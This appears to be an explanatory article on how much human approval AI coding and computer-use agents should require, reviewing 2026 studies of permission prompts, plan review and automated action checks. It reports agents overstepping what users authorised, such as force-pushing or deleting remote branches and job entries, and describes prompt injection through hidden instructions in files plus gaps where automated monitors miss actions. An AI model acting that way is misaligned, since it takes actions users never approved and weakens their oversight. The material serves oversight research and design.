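# How much human review an AI agent should require: personal use, teaching, medicine and law

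## What does it mean for an AI agent to ask before it acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. An action is a step the agent takes through a tool, such as running a command, sending a message, deleting a file or submitting a form. An agent with access to a folder can move the files itself instead of just explaining how to organise them, as a chatbot would. Anthropic sells two widely used agents, Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for general computer work, and OpenAI sells another, Codex.

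An AI agent's actions can do damage, so developers build in points where a person can check them first. Friction means anything that makes a person stop, look or decide before an agent's work proceeds or takes effect. A familiar example is a box with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons, but there are many other kinds, and all of them take somebody's time. People disagree about how much friction an agent should impose, partly because they want it for different reasons.

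### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types: "Tidy my project folder and email the summary." The agent might then do the following.

1. List the files and read enough of them to tell what they are.
2. Create subfolders, and move and rename files.
3. Delete what look like duplicates and stale drafts.
4. Write a one-page summary of the project.
5. Look up the address of whoever should receive it.
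6. Send the email.

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides an agent's tools into read tools, which look at things, and write tools, which change them. Write tools carry more risk, though the amount varies a good deal. A moved file can be moved back, but a permanently deleted file may be gone, and an email sent to the wrong person stays with that person. Reading is also risky because an attacker can plant instructions in a document or message, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a sentence hidden in a file the agent reads at step 1 could change the recipient of an email it sends at step 6.

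Things can go wrong even without an attacker, because the request itself may be ambiguous or incomplete. "Tidy" could mean sort or throw out, and "Email the summary" leaves out the recipient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a software project). The agent found branches on the remote server whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

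A person could step in before the agent does its work, during it or afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, makes much the same division, into specification, action and inspection. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which concerns software developers, divides the preparatory work into setting limits for the agent and drafting plans with it.

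### Before the work starts

The simplest form of friction is a limit on access. Cowork can reach only the folders that the user has connected, so a user who connects only the project folder protects the tax records in another folder, whatever the agent does later. The user makes that decision once and does not need to stay alert afterwards.

A sandbox is a technical limit on what the agent's commands can access. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of documentation for Codex, distinguishes this from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before going beyond that limit. Under the usual setting for local work, Codex can edit files in the user's workspace and run routine commands there without asking. It could sort the project folder without approval, but would probably have to ask before sending anything out.

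Users can also write standing rules, such as "never delete anything". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that when a rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it depends entirely on the agent's compliance, which a prompt injection can subvert. A rule enforced by separate software that blocks deletions is stronger because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

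Plan approval means reviewing everything an agent proposes to do before it starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. The user can then let the agent make all the edits or review them one at a time. For the project folder, a plan might propose moving sixty files into four subfolders, deleting twelve duplicates and emailing the summary to a colleague, Priya. If Priya left the company in March, the user can correct the plan before the agent sends the email.

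But the agent writes its plan before doing the work, and may then find something that changes the plan. Some products therefore combine plan approval with later checks. Anthropic's browser extension lets the agent act alone within an approved plan but still has it ask before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system, which a consent screen at the start does not let them do.

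### While the agent works

A permission prompt is a request that the user approve or refuse a single action before it runs. Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent products and found that some show the full command, others show a file's old and new text side by side, and a few show little more than "Allow this action?" At step 6, a prompt of that last kind would not show the user the recipient, the text or the attachments. Many prompts also offer "always allow", so that the user isn't asked the same question again. Each time the user chooses it, the agent can do more without asking.

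A checkpoint is a chosen point in a longer task where a person reviews the work so far. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes it as a pause in which the agent obtains permission, clarification or other input from a person. In the example, a checkpoint fits naturally between steps 2 and 3, when the files are in their new subfolders and the agent has deleted nothing. The person can then review the new arrangement once instead of answering a separate prompt for each of the sixty files.

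Users become less attentive after approving many routine prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. Most products therefore offer an auto-approve setting, which lets some or all actions run without asking the user. Sometimes a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the model to a bad decision. Some safe or routine actions skip the check. In current versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, so a user who changes no settings sees few prompts, and a model reviews most risky actions.

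Cowork offers manual approval, automatic approval with a check, and a setting that skips approvals. Under all three, it asks before permanently deleting a file. With approvals skipped, the agent in the example would stop to ask at step 3 but carry out step 6 without asking, even though Anthropic lists sending messages among the actions that are hard to undo, for which it advises manual approval.

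*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and organisations should choose according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deciding whether a particular check is worth its drawbacks is harder than this recommendation suggests.

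### After the work is done

Friction after the agent acts means reviewing the result, reading the log (the agent's record of its actions) and undoing what went wrong. The log matters because you can't tell from looking at a tidy folder that twelve files are missing.

*GoEX* (2024) proposed building agents so that people review outcomes instead of intermediate steps, with two protections: a way to undo actions, and limits on how much damage any action could do. Undo works well for files and databases that the user fully controls, but much less well for email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that undo should apply to consequences as well as commands, because restoring a file on one computer does not withdraw a version already released to the public. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labelling every tool action on a five-level scale of reversibility, because whether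 an agent is permitted to use a tool is separate from whether a mistake with it can be fixed. Their scheme also specifies when software must save the earlier state, since there may otherwise be nothing to restore.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose reversible actions where the task permits, such as saving a draft or using the recycle bin. If the agent moves the duplicates to the bin and leaves the email as a draft, the user can review the work when nearly all of it is done but before the files are permanently deleted or the email is sent, and then approve the email by pressing "Send".

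### Five roles for the user

All these methods change how much of the job the person does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. This is a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. Developers can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let one that can only use a calculator run all day unwatched. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. It illustrates them with a research task, but they apply equally well to the project folder.

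| Level | User's role | What happens with the folder | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user sorts the files and calls on the agent for small jobs, such as summarising one document | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user keeps the deletions | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which drafts matter and who the summary is for | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
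| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only for a password, an obstacle or a consequential step such as sending | Approve or refuse, and say beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, including sending the email | Read the log, or switch the agent off |

The right level depends on the task and the user. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and people who are building a skill, while level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where errors do little harm. They are wary of level 5 outside closed environments. Real tasks also mix the roles. For example, the same user might only observe the sorting but insist on approving the email.

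Permission prompts belong mostly to level 4, where Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They leave this question open, along with two related ones. An agent has to recognise which actions are consequential before it can ask about them, and it may get that wrong. An agent with aims contrary to the user's might also exploit an inattentive approver by gradually making riskier requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that a "human in the loop" is a safeguard that is simply present or absent. People at different points in the process see different information and have different workloads.

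### Four purposes of friction

Legal scholars studied this problem before agents were common. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a law might give a person in an automated decision, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and urge lawmakers to say which one they mean. Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains the decision only needs to understand it, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power at all. For agents, four purposes matter most.

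The most obvious reason for an agent to ask before it acts is to prevent harm. This works only if the reviewer sees what is about to happen, recognises that it is bad and can stop it. How reliably people do this is an empirical question.

Asking also confirms that the user authorised the action. This is a separate purpose from preventing harm, although the same prompt often serves both. Anthropic built auto mode to distinguish actions the user authorised from those merely related to the user's goal. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy their files may never have agreed to let it delete old drafts. An action can also be unauthorised but harmless, as when the agent finds a password in one of the files and uses it to look up Priya's address, or authorised but harmful, as when the user approves the deletions and loses the only copy of a contract. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*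 (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the duty of harm prevention to aviation and that of authorisation to autonomous weapons. An agent's user has both duties, usually while trying to get something else done.

Friction can also be meant to help the person learn. Mitchell and colleagues describe a method in which users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. With the project folder, the user would list the drafts worth keeping before looking at the agent's list. Most people would find this absurd for a routine clear-out, but for a trainee archivist, practice in choosing might be the purpose of the exercise, even if the agent's list was perfect.

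The remaining purpose of asking is to make someone answerable. An approval can leave a record of who decided. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for the messages the agent sends and the purchases it makes. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They contrast this with the "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame without having had any real control.

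A prompt can serve one of these purposes but not another. Suppose the agent asks, "Send the summary to Priya?" and shows the address but not the text. A yes confirms that the user wanted Priya to have the summary, and it makes the user answerable for sending it. But if the agent has copied salary figures into the summary, the prompt does nothing to stop them from being sent. An automated check that blocks the email prevents that harm without anyone making a decision.

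### Acting for oneself, for a student, for a client

Which purpose matters most depends on who sees the prompt and who is affected by the result. When someone uses an agent on their own computer, these are usually the same person. They gave the instruction and know roughly what they meant by it. If the contract disappears, the loss is mainly theirs, but seldom entirely, because it can also affect colleagues who share their folders or people who receive their emails.

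In teaching, the student runs the agent and answers its prompts, while the teacher is responsible for what the student learns. A student could approve every step sensibly and hand in flawless work without learning what the assignment was meant to teach. Someone who checked only whether the agent had avoided harm and had authorisation would find no problem.

A doctor or lawyer answers an agent's request for approval on behalf of someone else, who will probably never see it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The estimate may be right for most patients, and it takes a physician who knows this patient to see that it is wrong here. The doctor's approval also does not mean that the patient has approved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues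 that people who never delegated anything to an agent still need a way to challenge what it did, and that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

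## How well do people and automated checks catch an agent's harmful actions?

A permission prompt prevents harm only when the person answering it refuses the harmful action. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a human or model reviewer stops. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because harmful actions are rare and nobody reliably counts the ones that get through. In the largest attempt to measure it, Anthropic showed people dangerous commands and counted how many they refused.

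### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

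The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

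If every command had needed approval from the model and then from the tester, the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. The testers caught six of the 116 that the model let through. People who see every prompt seem to add almost nothing to the model's check. Someone who saw only the few actions that the model was unsure about might do better, but the experiment didn't include that.

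Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. This looks like approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been people who approve prompts quickly anyway.

Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may already have had the habit of clicking "Allow" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

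### How far the result carries

The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone who could lose a month's work or a customer's database has a better reason to read the screen. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often are not. The 13.6% catch rate is probably too low for people working on their own projects, but their rate would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode.

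Anthropic sells the product and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agreed with its main conclusion that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not do it safely. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

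People did much better in the closest independent experiment. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests. But half of the requests were harmful, and reviewing them was the volunteers' only task. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw one bad command in a long series of good ones, which is much closer to ordinary use. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

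People do even worse when the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who saw a standard disclaimer reported anything unusual afterwards, compared with 25% of those who got warnings that interrupted their work. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others. The study measured whether people noticed a deception, which is harder than refusing a command they can see, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 13.6%.

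Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

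Nobody assigned those users to a mode, so they may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. In that case, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the reviewing were equally good. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If auto mode's blocks make a session more likely to be flagged, its flagged sessions will include more harmless ones. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of serious harm in ordinary use. The gap is consistent with the experiment but would be poor evidence on its own.

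### What a 97% approval rate means

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Many people took the 93% figure as proof that nobody was reading the prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber called human review a formality that users rush through to get on with their work.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve actions carelessly, because most of what an agent proposes is fine. If one action in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated check approves about 99% of the actions that reach it, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overreaching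 actions. The check approves so many actions because nearly all of them are acceptable, not because it gets tired of reviewing them.

The approval rate has to be read alongside the catch rate, which shows that people are missing harmful actions. Not every approval is a sign of trust, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. That matters if a developer uses past approvals to decide what the agent may do next. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related worry that poor oversight can reinforce itself if developers train models on people's responses.

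The problem is much older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, which found that people almost automatically accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2013, a large field study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, so people can apparently pay attention to some warnings even if they ignore many others.

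### Where people review well

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

Some of this gap exists because "no" means something different in each case. Someone who declines a plan in Claude Code can stay in plan mode and tell the agent what to change, so a rejection may only be a request for changes. Plans also give the user more to disagree with. Nobody planted harmful steps in these plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch them. It does show that people engage with plans, which they must do to catch anything, but a user could argue at length about a plan's structure and still miss the line that deletes a database.

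Still, there is good reason to expect people to review plans better than permission prompts. When users review a plan, they judge whether it matches what they wanted, which they know better than anyone. When they answer a permission prompt, they often have to judge whether a particular command is safe. That may take technical knowledge they don't have, and they may be in the middle of a task and have already answered many prompts that day.

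A survey of 203 developers fits this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half said they stepped in because the agent had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports, and the difference may arise because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they run dangerous commands.

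The survey also shows that careful review of code doesn't carry over to careful review of an agent's other actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the association remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's old and new text side by side, tended to approve actions more carefully. The researchers suggest that a diff gives the developer something concrete to check.

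*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged people's files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned off approval prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt might show a short command to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

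Better information helps a lot. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different prompt, with these results.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
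| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. The fourth design adds a sentence saying that the file was built from the raw invoices.

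Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them could be chance, because the groups were small. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer, which is tolerable a few times a day but probably not a hundred. If people had to read that much at every step, the fatigue that Anthropic measured might well return.

### How the automated check decides

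Anthropic says that three kinds of action normally skip the model that checks actions in auto mode: those that only read or search, edits to files inside the project folder, and anything the user has already allowed by a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Anthropic exempts the edits because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. Auto mode suspends very broad rules that would let the agent run any code. In June 2026, nearly half of the users active in the terminal had written such a rule, one that amounted to allowing any command.

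Everything else goes to the model, including most terminal commands, requests to websites and the use of outside services. The model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. This saves computation because most actions clear the first stage.

Both stages use the same instructions, which include more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing other people's review. After checking an action against them, the model considers any exceptions and then checks whether the user authorised the action. This last check is deliberately strict. It treats only what the user has asked for as authorised, so anything the agent chose for itself needs the user's approval.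 For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as an instruction to fix it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and email a summary. The agent could read the files and write the summary without any check. If it used a terminal command to delete old drafts, the model should notice that the user never mentioned deletion. The email is harder to judge. The user plainly wanted to send one, but if the agent rather than the user chose Priya as the recipient, the model should hesitate.

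When the model blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. It often does this without the user's help. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also write rules that always trigger a prompt, and these still apply in auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. The model is designed always to block a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. To carry out one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

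OpenAI's Auto-review checks an action only when Codex asks to go outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

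### What the automated check misses

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. Its first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so the second stage greatly reduces interruptions but adds some risk. Because the 17% miss rate represents about nine cases in a sample of only 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

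In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had said to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the project. Force-pushing was one way to do the cleanup, but the user hadn't specified it. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated this as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

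In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but a vague scope, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where jobs with similar names were off limits. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. Even among the unsafe actions that its model examined, auto mode missed 70%, and it blocked nearly a third of the safe ones.

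The other missed actions never reached the model, because they were edits to files in the project folder. For example, an agent that can't find the usual command for cancelling a job might delete the job's entry from the file that lists them. The effect is the same, but auto mode treats the deletion as routine editing. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using whatever tool was available and wasn't trying to evade anything.

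Their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as they say themselves. They designed requests in which permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side, whereas Anthropic used mistakes from ordinary work. Their test environments also kept the files that controlled live systems inside the project folder, which made the gap in coverage matter more. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the model more information about what it is protecting. Even with these caveats, the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of task. More specific requests didn't clearly help. Auto mode missed 88% of unsafe actions after the vaguest requests and 81% after the most explicit, but the lowest rate, 73%, was for requests between those extremes. The 89% in the August experiment was for clearly dangerous commands, the easiest kind to recognise.

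A second weakness is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files. A settings file in each project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove leftovers in one project and the source code in another. They compared several automated checks on 682 tasks that could lead to harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. On a further set of tasks, in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers ran auto mode's software with other companies' models, so these results are stronger evidence about the design than about the product people use.

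To fix this, they ran each command first in a sealed copy of the workspace, gave the checking model a short report of what had changed, and undid the changes if the model rejected them. Replacing auto mode's own check with this one reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. In their own software, the model still took about three seconds to decide with the extra evidence, though preparing the sealed copy took a little longer. Both models and people appear to judge an action much better when they can see its consequences and not only its name.

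Adversarial testing of both companies' checks also found attacks that got past them, including some that still worked after Anthropic had strengthened its own. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a check ever to give firm guarantees. The newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends using hard limits as well, because a firewall rule blocks the same traffic every time, while a model's judgement can vary. Willison goes further and would put most of the effort into keeping dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach. That seems right for anything the agent doesn't need, but it helps less with the project folder, where the agent has to be able to change files to do what the user asked.

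### Authorisation and accountability

The evidence so far is about catching harmful actions. An approval prompt can also confirm that the user authorised an action and make someone answerable for it, and a model that blocks 89% of dangerous commands doesn't automatically do either.

An automated check can compare an action with what the user has said, but it can't supply a decision the user never made. If someone typed "tidy" without considering whether that covered last year's drafts, even a very capable model can't find the answer in the conversation. A better model would guess more accurately what the user would say, and a good guess is all people want for most small choices, but correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their agreement. Staying within the permissions the user has set doesn't amount to agreement either. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that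 an agent can respect all of these permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

The natural remedy is for the agent to ask the user, but auto mode somewhat discourages this. According to its documentation, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A block can lead to a question only if the model detects that consent is missing, and failing to detect this is its most common error.

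Manual prompts shouldn't get too much credit by comparison, because a user who clicks "Allow" without reading approves the action without really deciding whether it should go ahead. Judging by the August experiment, a great many approvals are given this way. A user who lets auto mode handle routine commands but writes a rule requiring a prompt before any email may well make more real decisions than one who answers two hundred prompts a day.

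Accountability is harder to hand over to a model. A model can record what it allowed, but it can't apologise to a customer, lose its job or pay compensation, so responsibility has to rest with the user, the employer who set the rules or the company that sells the agent. The companies have not offered to take it. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. Mitchell and colleagues complain that users bear almost all the burden of oversight but mostly lack the means to carry it out.

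Manual approval at least records who approved a command, but it may not be fair to hold that person responsible. Of the four conditions Crootof, Kaminski and Price set out (power, information, judgment and time), someone answering their sixtieth prompt about an unfamiliar script has little beyond the power to refuse. The record also wouldn't show that 95% of people in their position would have approved the command too, which is roughly what Anthropic found. Such approvals may give an organisation little protection, even if they identify someone to blame.

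An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers catch harmful actions in their own work, which no vendor's study can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad actions to those that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also suggests tracking how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long they spend on each. For past cases where the right answer isn't obvious, someone should work it out with enough time and resources, then compare it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

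## How do people's views of approval change with experience?

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both trends among Claude Code users. Those with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

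A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can object at the next prompt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to object before the work is finished. For example, when an agent sorts a project folder, a new user might answer a prompt for every file it moves, while an experienced user might let it run and stop it after noticing that it is filing invoices under "Correspondence". Anthropic interprets its figures as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

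That may well be right for many users, but both figures are averages, so they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. Some users could be letting the agent run unwatched while others interrupt more than they used to. The interruption rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely, because a turn with more actions gives the user more chances to step in. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

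Users also interrupt mostly to steer the agent. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. A person can redirect slow work in time, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that experienced users stay involved, but it gives little reason to think they would catch a rare disaster.

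Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The low rate at which people catch problems in permission prompts supports that conclusion better than the figures on how often they interrupt the agent.

### What users did with their settings

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can run any code it is given. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

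Some of these users may not have realized they were allowing everything, because "Let it use Python" sounds like permission for only one program. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so heavy users count for more. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but a single click was enough to put someone in that group.

Both sets of figures describe a product that asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people finding a setting they already wanted. Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. People who start now may never go through a period of reading approval prompts, so there is no reason to expect the February pattern to repeat.

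### Trust, habit, or different people?

Experienced users might want fewer approval prompts because they have learned how reliable the agent is. That would be justified trust and a good reason to listen to them. They might instead have stopped paying attention to prompts that nearly always turn out to be fine (habituation). Or perhaps few people change their views, and those who dislike prompts are more likely to keep using the product (a selection effect).

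Some evidence suggests that people supervise agents less as they come to trust them. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It is sensible to intervene less when a tool has improved.

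But trust in agents seems to vary mainly from person to person, even though it should vary with the job if it's based on evidence. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and some of it could come from individual developers trusting agents more with particular jobs. Developers who granted more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards. For six of seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

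*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that 33.6% of users said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all much alike. This change happens over months and is separate from the fall in attention within a single session. The developer Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, describes a list of allowed commands that grew to dozens of entries, each from a moment when he stopped reading and clicked "allow". Jim Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* (the title includes the name of the setting that turns off Claude Code's prompts), describes someone partway through a long task reasoning that "the last ten were fine". He writes that by then he is skipping the permissions anyway, but still has to sit at the keyboard to do it.

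Selection gets less attention than the other two, though it could account for a lot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users auto-approve everything, the other 800 approve by hand, and nobody ever switches. If all 200 auto-approvers reach 750 sessions but only 300 of the others do, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% of new users to 40% of those who remain.

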